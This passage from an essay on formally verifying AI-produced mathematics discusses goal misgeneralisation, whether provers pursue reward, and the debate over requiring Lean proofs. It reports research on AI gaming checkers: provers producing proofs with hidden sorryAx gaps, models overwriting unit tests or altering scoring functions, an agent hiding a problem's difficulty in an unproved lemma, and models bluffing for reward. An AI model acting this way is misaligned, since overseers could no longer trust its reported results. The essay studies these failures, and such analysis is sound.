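    level + inflow - used ≤ 100 := by
  linarith
```

The hypothesis `world` is the world model, which here is the assumption that people only take water out. The hypothesis `controller` limits what the AI may do, and the conclusion is the safety specification. Any controller that stays within the limit is safe, regardless of how it was trained or what it tends to pursue, so nobody has to interpret its weights.

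No proof can show that `world` is true. If a blocked pipe pushes water back into the tank, `used` becomes negative and the tank may overflow, even though the theorem is still correct. Proofs about software have a smaller version of this weakness. They rely on a model of the processor, but processors, unlike the weather, the human body or a financial market, are designed to follow a written standard.

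One reply is that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, including backflow up to some limit, and the guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most *ε* if the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most *δ*. Then

chance of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*

This bound makes the argument precise but also shows its limit. If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and a better proof will barely lower it. The remaining risk depends on *δ*, which people have to estimate from experiments and experience.

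Another reply is that the assumptions are written down, so people can criticise them and instruments can monitor them. A meter on the tank's outlet could shut the inflow valve as soon as it detected backflow. This is an advantage over a system that has only passed tests, where the assumptions are implicit. Written assumptions are most useful for simple engineered systems that can be stopped safely. For an AI that gives medical or political advice, people can't yet write a world model that is both accurate and simple enough to reason about, and they would struggle to state "no harm" as a formula.

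### When an inexact checker is good enough

Systems that optimize against a checker can stay competitive even when the checker is inexact. Developers train leading coding models on test suites that accept some wrong programs. AlphaEvolve used a simulator to find a scheduling rule that saves Google computing capacity. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a learned grader and no formal proofs.

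The evidence better supports the weaker claim that, in all three cases, a check was easy enough to repeat many times and right often enough to guide the search or the training. AlphaEvolve and DeepSeekMath-V2 also had slower, better final checks, through measurements in real data centres and marking by experts respectively. No system in these tests has come close to the human standard on tasks where specialists need days to reach a single useful verdict, as they did for the two AI papers. Models that work without an outside checker have no advantage on such tasks either, because their developers face the same shortage of reliable feedback.

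The loss of reliability depends on the checker. A test suite may pass a program that fails on other inputs, and a simulator's errors carry over into the design. A learned grader also makes the objective somewhat less explicit. Anyone can read DeepSeekMath-V2's marking scale, but the grader's weights determine how it applies that scale to a particular proof. In the finished system, the same model writes and grades the proofs, so the checker is no longer separate from the model.

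## What an outside checker reveals about a model's goals

When the checker is a separate program like Lean, people can read exactly what a system has to produce. But they can't tell from the checker what goal the model has learned, which is distinct from both the objective it was given and its output.

The given objective is what people have written down. For a prover, this is the formal statement and the rule for accepting a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) writes the rule as a function of the proof *Y*:

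*g*(*Y*) = 1 if Lean accepts *Y*, and 0 otherwise

The output is the finished proof, which anyone can recheck in Lean even if it is too long to read. The learned goal is whatever the trained network tends to pursue. Nobody writes this goal down, and the score gives no direct information about it because the score depends only on the proof. Two networks with different goals get the same reward if they return the same proof.

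### How a network can learn a different goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes what people or a training process optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. People design bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't search for ways to do it. The paper defines a network as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training might produce such a network, or one that only follows useful rules of thumb.

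AlphaProof's tree search for proofs is ordinary code that people wrote, and it runs outside the neural network. A high solve rate doesn't show whether the network also searches internally.

The paper gives an example of how a learned goal can differ from the given objective. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. Only a new maze, with a blue door and some other red object, would show which goal the agent had learned.

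*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, in a simple video game. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

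In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in a language model. The prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model replied "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask a question before answering.

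Shah and colleagues call behaviour "consistent with" a goal if it accomplishes that goal well in a given setting. The network doesn't need to represent the goal internally, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

### Three goals that earn the same reward

A prover could learn at least three goals that fit its training equally well:

- prove this statement
- close goals by any means the checker accepts
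- reproduce familiar proof patterns

All three goals lead to accepted proofs if the training theorems are provable and resemble one another, and the model can't find a weakness in the checker. The table shows how equally skilled provers with these goals would differ in other situations.

| Situation | "Prove this statement" | "Close goals by any accepted means" | "Reproduce familiar proof patterns" |
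|---|---|---|---|
| An equivalent rewording of a theorem it can prove | Succeeds about as often | Succeeds about as often | Succeeds less often |
| A false statement and a way to fool the checker | Returns no proof | Fools the checker | Tries its usual steps |
| A true statement with a long proof and an easy way to fool the checker | Writes the long proof | Fools the checker | Does whichever is more familiar |

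Varied training can help keep a model from relying on familiar patterns, as moving the coin did. The goal of getting proofs accepted by any means is harder to train away. It agrees with the checker in every case by definition, so rewards from that checker can't count against it. Developers need a stricter check to distinguish it from the goal of writing correct proofs.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) applied a stricter check to three open provers. They accepted any proof that compiled and didn't contain `sorry`, then listed the axioms each accepted proof depended on. With 32 attempts per problem, their search method using DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced accepted proofs for 27 Putnam problems, but 11 of these depended on `sorryAx`, so they had a hidden gap. With 128 attempts, 19 of the 44 accepted proofs had the same problem. The gaps came from a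 tactic called `apply?`, which can leave a goal unproved without the word `sorry` appearing in the proof. The other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, produced no such proofs.

So the three provers behaved very differently under the same rule for accepting proofs. However, they differ in many ways, and the result doesn't show that DeepSeek's model was trying to fool the checker. It may just have picked up a habit that sometimes worked. The trick never succeeded on the physics benchmarks, perhaps because the model didn't know the material well enough to set it up. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this distinction for AI systems in general, arguing that a model can write the expected answers to faulty tests into a program out of rote habit, without wanting reward or influence.

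Better evidence that provers rely on familiar patterns comes from *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), which tested provers on 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each of the 488 problems in miniF2F. On the validation half of the benchmark, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 78.4% of the original problems with eight attempts each, but an average of 71.1% when given a randomly chosen rewording. For some problems, however, the model failed all 64 attempts at the original statement but proved a reworded version in all 16 attempts.

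Other tests gave similar results. In *MathAdv* (2026), most models solved the original problem and failed an equivalent version more often than the reverse. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that every prover they tested was less accurate on altered versions of known problems. Olejniczak and colleagues mainly tested provers that don't reason at length before writing a proof, so the newest general models may be less sensitive to wording.

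These failures are not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, though, because a prover that fails on a rewording usually accomplishes nothing, whereas the agent in the video game competently did something else. The results show that the prover's skill depends on familiar wording, but they don't establish what its goal is.

False statements are a more direct test, but skill affects the results here too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for declaring a statement derivable, even without evidence and whether or not it is. Bluffing was less common in models that were better at producing evidence a program could check. A model may therefore bluff because it can't find an honest answer that earns the reward, and might stop once it can.

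### Does a prover pursue its reward?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not have anything to do with reward. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise and pick up rubbish, but the robot need not come to care about the button. Similarly, a network rewarded when Lean accepts its proofs need not have Lean's acceptance as its goal.

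For a prover, this means that an accepted proof by induction makes the model more likely to use induction in similar cases. The model doesn't have to represent that Lean accepted the proof. Turner would call it a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would have to prefer an invalid proof that Lean accepts to a valid proof that a faulty version of Lean rejects.

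One objection is that some networks can learn to seek reward even when trained by the methods Turner has in mind. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and only the left one gives reward. If the network receives no input, it learns to press left and will keep pressing left if the reward moves to the right button. But if it can see its past rewards, it can learn to switch after a few failures, without further training. The same training algorithm can produce both networks, but only the second one's behaviour tracks the reward.

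Provers differ in whether they have access to their past rewards. AlphaProof's network receives a proof state but no record of its past rewards. A general language model in a loop with Lean receives every acceptance and rejection, and can change its approach in response. Its pretraining text probably also included a great deal about AI systems and rewards, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed how starting from a language model would change his argument.

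He also limits the argument to training that directly makes rewarded actions more likely. AlphaProof chooses tactics partly by their estimated value, so the system as a whole optimises a learned estimate of its reward. This can be seen in the search code, regardless of what the network itself has learned.

The fact that some models game test suites doesn't refute Turner's view either, as he explains in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but its goal may or may not be the reward it gets for passing.

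### What changes when a user edits the theorem

A user can change a prover's target with one edit to the theorem statement, without retraining the network. In *NanoProof* (2026), the network receives the current Lean state as text, followed by a marker that determines whether it outputs a tactic or an estimate of how promising the state is. If the user replaces a theorem with its negation, the network receives different text and Lean stops accepting proofs of the original.

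A user can redirect a chatbot just as quickly by changing the prompt, but the checker enforces the change. If a prover drifts back to the earlier question or answers an easier one, as a chatbot might, Lean returns an error.

The edit doesn't change the network's weights, which determine the tactics it suggests and how promising it rates each state. If it has learned to try induction on every problem about whole numbers, it will probably try induction on the new theorem too. Changing the rule for accepting proofs doesn't change the weights either. Rejecting every proof that depends on `sorryAx` removes DeepSeek's faulty proofs from the results, but the model will keep writing them until someone trains it differently. AlphaProof can adapt its weights to a single hard problem, but this takes far more computation than an ordinary search.

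Users can partly work around these habits by editing the wording. If a prover makes *N* attempts at a theorem, spread equally over *K* equivalent versions, and proves version *i* with probability *s*ᵢ on each attempt, then its chance of success is

1 − (1 − *s*₁)^(*N*/*K*) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)^(*N*/*K*)

assuming the attempts are independent. Suppose the prover never succeeds on the original wording but succeeds half the time on another. Eight attempts at the original will fail, while four at each version have a 94% chance of success. Olejniczak and colleagues used this method on a set of transformed inequalities, and the share that DeepSeek's prover solved in 64 attempts rose from 37.3% to 45.5%.

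### Looking inside provers and game-playing networks

If behaviour can't settle what a prover is aiming at, its internal workings might. Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, compared a prover's internal activity on prompts with and without informal reasoning in ordinary language. They took the average difference between the two as a direction *u*, and then added a multiple of it to the activity *v* while the model was writing a proof:

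*v*′ = *v* + 0.8*u*

This raised the share of miniF2F problems solved by InternLM2.5-StepProver from 48.2% to 66.4%. Two other provers improved by only 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points. The direction seems to correspond to reasoning informally alongside the formal steps. That isn't evidence of a goal, since a prover with any of the three goals above might benefit from reasoning more.

Researchers have gone further with networks that play games, where plans are easier to define. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. On one very large level, the network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, but adjusting the weights made it extend further. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) finds that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents future moves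 even without the tree search that normally runs alongside it.

However, researchers can't predict what the network will do just from finding such an algorithm. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of chess puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but chose a different one in its final output. It usually replaced a sharp move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one. When the researchers weakened the network's attention to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles, which suggests that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the winning move.

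Leela trains its network to imitate the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. The training objective therefore favored the winning moves, but the network had learned a preference that was useful in ordinary games and persisted in puzzles where it conflicted with that objective. The full program could still find the right moves, but it needed more search to do so.

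AlphaProof's search comes from the same family as Leela's, so its network might also work out an unusual step but rank a familiar one higher, leaving the search to recover the unusual step. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Sandmann and colleagues call it an open question whether their finding extends to mathematical reasoning. Leela's network chooses from a limited set of legal moves, while a prover can write an unlimited range of tactics. A "safe" lemma is also much harder to define than a safe chess move.

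A prover may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that in their video-game agent, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned to rely on different stand-ins for the coin. A prover's network also has to suggest steps and judge how promising a state is, and these two abilities could likewise rely on different stand-ins for the intended goal.

### When the learned goal matters less

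Many uses of a prover don't require knowing the model's goals. If the formal statement means what the user intended, the checker is exact, and the user relies only on the theorem being true, then the user gets what they wanted whatever the model's goal was. A proof that Lean accepts is equally good evidence for the theorem whether the model was aiming only to pass the check or to understand number theory.

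This is a strong argument for the design, because it replaces a question that researchers can't yet answer with ones they can investigate. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. They relied on the formal statement, the list of axioms and the results from several kernels, and didn't need a theory of Claude's motives. When an AlphaProof Nexus agent hid the whole difficulty of a problem in one unproved lemma, Lean reported the `sorry`, whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour. A model that aims to seem convincing is more of a problem in a long prose proof, since it may be best at hiding the mistakes that readers find hardest to spot.

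The learned goal matters again when one of the argument's conditions fails. If the statement accidentally assumes that a prime number equals 4, a model whose goal is to prove what the author meant might point out the contradiction, while one whose goal is only acceptance would use it to finish the proof. Likewise, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture needed bugs in two kernels, and a model that looks for such bugs is much more likely to find them than one trying to do mathematics.

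The model also chooses among outputs that the checker would accept. For a pure theorem, this may affect only how readable the proof is, but for other tasks the choice can be essential. Suppose a user wants a secret 300-digit prime, along with a proof that it is prime. There are roughly 10²⁹⁷ such primes, and Lean would accept a correct proof for any of them, including one that somebody else already knows. The user's security would therefore depend on how the model picked the number.

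Nor can the checker show whether a prover that returns no proof has simply given up early.

Some systems also choose what to prove. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), a language model makes up to 16 attempts to prove each conjecture the system has generated, and can abandon any it judges unprovable. Lean checks the proofs but has no influence over which conjectures the system generates, so a system that favored easy ones could fill a library with correct but unneeded theorems.

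The argument is weakest for general agents, because much of what they do never passes through the checker. AlphaProof's network can only suggest tactics and estimate their value. A coding agent may be able to edit files, run programs and use the internet, and checking its proof doesn't reveal what else it did while producing the proof. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cases in which trained models overwrote unit tests, altered scoring functions or ended a program early to get a passing score. Running Lean on a separate machine can protect the proof check from this kind of interference, but it can't show how the same model will behave on other tasks, such as managing someone's email.

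## Whether mathematicians should require formal proof of AI results

A mathematician who wants to use a theorem proved by a model needs a reason to believe the proof, whatever the model's objective was. After OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, mathematicians disagreed about whether that reason should be a formal proof. They argued about whether formal proof is necessary for trusting an AI result, whether it is sufficient, who should pay for it, and whether a correct proof that nobody can read contributes anything to mathematics. These questions are separate, so someone can want a Lean proof of every AI result and still think that most such proofs do little for mathematics.

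### Is formal proof necessary?

The main argument for requiring formal proof is that models make errors that look plausible. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) lists these errors first among the threats to the field. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

Human authors have usually checked their arguments, can answer questions about them and have reputations to lose, so readers have some reason to trust a paper before reading it. An AI-written proof may come with none of these assurances. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, points out that even the person who prompted the model may not understand the result. A Lean proof gives readers a different reason for trust. In *Mathematics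 in the age of AI* (2026), Tao describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

Referees are also scarce. If refereeing a paper took 50 hours (an illustrative figure), the October manuscripts alone would occupy one full-time referee for about 20 years. Some important human proofs already go unread. Emily Riehl's slides *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* quote Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who had doubts about one of his own proofs and said that, as far as he knew, every study group on the subject had stopped before reaching it.

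Even expert human readers can be slow to find errors. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had found problems with the help of AI models. The draft came out a year earlier than planned, so it isn't a fair sample of finished human work. But the people who found the problems didn't need a Lean proof to find them.

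Formal proof isn't always necessary, because experts have also confirmed AI proofs by reading them, as they did with OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Guo (2026) argues in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that proofs should meet the same standard of correctness with or without AI. A rule that applied only to AI results wouldn't have to violate this, since readers can hold every theorem to one standard and still ask for more evidence when they know less about how the author works.

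*Responsible Release* makes the need for formal proof depend on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, the usual process of preprint, peer review and talks is enough. If nobody understands it yet, the company that produced it should formalise the proof as far as possible. This seems a better rule than one based on whether AI was involved, because it requires formal proof where the ordinary reasons for trust are missing.

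### Is formal proof sufficient?

Hales argues that Lean is reliable, starting with its logic. Most mathematicians learn set theory as the foundation of their subject, but Lean uses type theory, in which a paradoxical expression such as "the set of all sets that don't contain themselves" is a syntax error. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's. The paper also translates a version of that type theory into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets, so a contradiction in that version would produce a contradiction in the strengthened set theory, where nobody has found one.

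This argument covers the logic but not the software. On Xena, Buzzard writes that he thinks Lean code is an important signal once it has passed his four-question audit. He rejects the view that Lean code makes a paper definitely correct, and also the view that soundness bugs make the code almost worthless as evidence. In mid-November, nobody had applied the audit systematically to many of the October papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

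The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton reject the approach altogether. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading its proof, criticising it, generalising it and using it in other work. They argued that nobody would do this with long, dull computer-generated verifications of programs, so these could not earn the same trust. They also expected that, for almost all theorems, nobody would ever write out a formal deduction. That prediction now looks much less likely to hold.

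In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the October release. They object that the formal specification or the checker may be wrong, and that a proof people can't read is useless even if it is right.

Their example of a faulty specification is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces:

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

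Euler's formula for polyhedra states that vertices − edges + faces = 2. It holds for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it has 16, 24 and 12, which gives 4. Euler had no definition of a polyhedron that excluded these shapes, and mathematicians arrived at one only after about a century of counterexamples.

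Lean would have exposed part of this problem. If the definition of a solid had included picture frames, the formula would have been false and nobody could have completed a proof. A definition limited to convex solids would have allowed a proof, but checking it in Lean would not have shown whether a broader theorem was possible or worth having, which people still have to judge.

DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle and formal provers will always report failure. When they wrote this, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had already passed Lean's checks.

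They object that the checker depends on other software, such as a compiler and an operating system, that people also have to trust. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a program's code can't establish that it is safe, because the tools that inspect and run the code could be compromised. They also fear a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma in a shared library could let people prove anything, and the fault could spread unnoticed through later work.

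Kernel bugs are a real danger, but formal libraries have a defence that the ordinary literature lacks. After developers fix a kernel, they can run every stored proof through it again, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. Nobody can reread every published paper after finding a common mistake. DeMillo and Lipton blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but according to de Moura's postmortem, the two bugs were unrelated.

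How long a false Lean proof could survive is partly an empirical question, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on it between two people. Max, who expects problems, points out that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, has a different objection. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he accepts that theorems verified in Lean are true, but calls this acceptance "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to believe anything without a compelling reason. Lean automates the sceptic's role by requiring a justification for every step, so someone who learns only that the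 proof passed has not taken part in the dialogue.

However, mathematicians already rely on authority whenever they cite a theorem whose proof they haven't read. Trusting Lean is also more like trusting a measuring instrument than an expert's word, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check with another kernel. This addresses the worry about whether the theorem is true but not Friedman's concern about training, because he learned to think as a mathematician partly by defending his claims against his teachers' challenges.

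### Who should pay, and for what?

Formalisation takes much less work than it used to. In 2008, Hales wrote that formalising one page of a mathematics textbook typically took a week of human labour. In September 2026, OpenAI formalised and verified its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Much of the remaining work is in reviewing the result. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that AI agents now produce formal work too large for any one person to read and check from end to end.

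*Responsible Release* says AI companies should do most of this work. It recommends that they formalise their proofs, supply a challenge file for Comparator, search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, and rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper. It also recommends that they publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. If nobody understands a result, the paper says the company should help pay for people to work it out, but existing nonprofit institutions should decide which projects get the money.

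DeMillo and Lipton agree that the producer has to show why a result deserves attention, but they propose that a person do this in a talk. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks at its meetings, so a company could choose one theorem and send someone to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result but a poor test of correctness, since no audience can check a 199-page proof during a talk.

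A universal rule would be harder on individual mathematicians than on large companies, which can easily afford to formalise their results. A mathematician without access to a strong model or a powerful computer may not be able to do so. The Leiden Declaration therefore asks authors to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate".

Formal proof can also help referees decide what to read first. If a paper's Lean code passes the checks, a referee can compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper, then spend the remaining time on whether the result is interesting, properly credited and well explained. The referee still can't assume that the written proof is correct, because it may differ from the one in Lean, as Bastounis and colleagues showed. A missing formal proof isn't evidence of an error, and rejecting papers for lacking one would penalise subjects whose definitions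 are not yet in Mathlib.

Some existing papers would suit this process. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The author lists which cited results remain unformalised and where the formal statements differ from the text, and reports reading the main text in full and checking the main Lean definitions. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) warns that its new Lean definitions could contain errors, even though the author has inspected them.

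*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public website where mathematicians would discuss, correct and eventually validate AI results. This would make the checking more visible, but mathematicians would still have to find time to do it.

### What institutions require

So far, institutions have mostly made rules about disclosure, responsibility and volume, and have treated formal proof as optional or recommended. The Leiden Declaration makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of AI-assisted work. It also recommends that mathematical organisations hold such work to standards that might include human descriptions of the central arguments and formal verification "when appropriate". The declaration has no means of enforcement.

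The London Mathematical Society supports publishing work that relies on computer-aided proofs, and it tells authors what to submit and how its journals will review such work. Even *Formalized Mathematics*, a journal of computer-checked mathematics, accepts only humans as authors and holds them responsible for the validity of their work. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to go further and require detailed accounts of how authors used AI.

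arXiv, the site where mathematicians commonly post papers before peer review, has limited how much people can submit. Each author may now post two papers a month, Gooding (2026) reports, because low-quality AI submissions were overwhelming the moderators. At that rate, one author would need 30 years to post 722 papers. The limit applies to everyone, and Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, describes the sharper debate that followed about protecting the scientific literature. A cap reduces the moderators' workload, but it doesn't show which papers are correct.

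The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only after a suitable journal or other approved outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. These conditions don't include a formal proof. Even if an approved outlet published the Riemann proof immediately, the institute could not consider it before December 2028. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

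The public repository *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* has a much simpler rule: a proof of one of its formal statements counts as a solution if the proof contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's standard axioms. The solver doesn't have to publish the proof, wait or persuade anyone. But the repository's statements of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem are incomplete, so the rule can't yet work for those two problems.

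### Is an unreadable proof a contribution?

Even if a formal statement is right and the kernels have no bugs, DeMillo and Lipton would object that a Lean verdict conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. They value a proof because people can learn its techniques and use them on other problems.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proof is a special kind of justification because a reader can in principle check it without taking anyone's word for it, although they accept that mathematicians often trust one another outside their own areas. For a reader to check a proof this way, people have to be able to understand and share it. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years just to read the original Riemann proof.

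One reply is that a proof can become more readable. At ten seconds a line, the shorter version by Sernau and colleagues would take about 26 days to read. Most lines take longer than that to understand, and a shorter file isn't necessarily clearer. Still, the objection may apply only to the first version of a proof.

People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. Miller's test, a standard way to check whether a number *n* is prime, tries every base up to 2(ln *n*)². Its answer is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge and Claude also proved. DeMillo and Lipton note that a theorem of the form "if the conjecture holds, then…" is valid whether or not the conjecture is true. But someone relying on the test needs the hypothesis to be true.

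*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares formal proofs with computer programs. People accept a trained neural network that beats a human at chess as a working program, even though nobody can explain how it wins. The comparison shows that something can do its job without being understood, but the dispute is about what a mathematical proof is supposed to do.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks the purpose of mathematics is to improve human understanding. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the late Fields medallist Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. One of Bessis's own best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, which other mathematicians later used in a 700-page book. He argues that solving a hard conjecture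 used to be good evidence that someone had found a new concept, so mathematicians could reward theorems and get concepts as well. AI weakens that connection, he says, by producing proofs that people can't learn from.

However, some AI proofs give people new ideas, as OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture did, and these are contributions even by Bessis's standard. A formal proof also doesn't stop anyone from writing a readable one. Patrick Massot, who works on formalisation, argues in *Why formalize mathematics?* that formalisers want to add a tool without losing any that mathematicians already have.

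According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao has warned that undigested machine solutions can "contaminate" a problem, because people who already know the answer have less reason to look for their own, more illuminating route to it. He also wrote on Lean's discussion forum in November 2025 that much of the value of human research lies in the failed attempts and comparisons along the way. Some of that value reaches readers through choices such as notation and the order of ideas.

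Early evidence suggests that AI proofs differ from human ones in structure. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. AI proofs from different runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs, measured by the results they cited. A different structure may make a proof harder to follow, but the comparison doesn't establish that it does.

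Tao treats readability as a matter of degree. According to Torres, he ordered three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The first was a readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluids can break down, the second was the incomplete proof for Navier–Stokes without an external force, and the third was the Riemann proof.

Tao also divides the work on a proof into generation, verification, exposition, publication and canonicalisation, according to the summary in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026). In canonicalisation, mathematicians replace the first proof of a theorem with the right one. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao's argument that the profession should give less credit for being first and more for these later stages. On this view, a Lean-only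 proof is a real but unfinished contribution. Tao expects AI to get better at exposition too, though he warns that a very polished explanation might remove difficulties that readers learn from.

Many of the people in this dispute agree on the main facts about the Riemann proof. McBurnett quotes Buzzard, who has spent years promoting Lean, as saying in November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but he thought extracting the proof's ideas would take years. DeMillo and Lipton, however, also dispute how far anyone can rely on the checker.

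The others disagree mainly about what mathematics is for. Hales values it for being consistent and for reliably supporting science and civilisation. A theorem that Lean has checked can provide both before anyone understands the proof, but Bessis thinks most of the work on such a theorem remains to be done.
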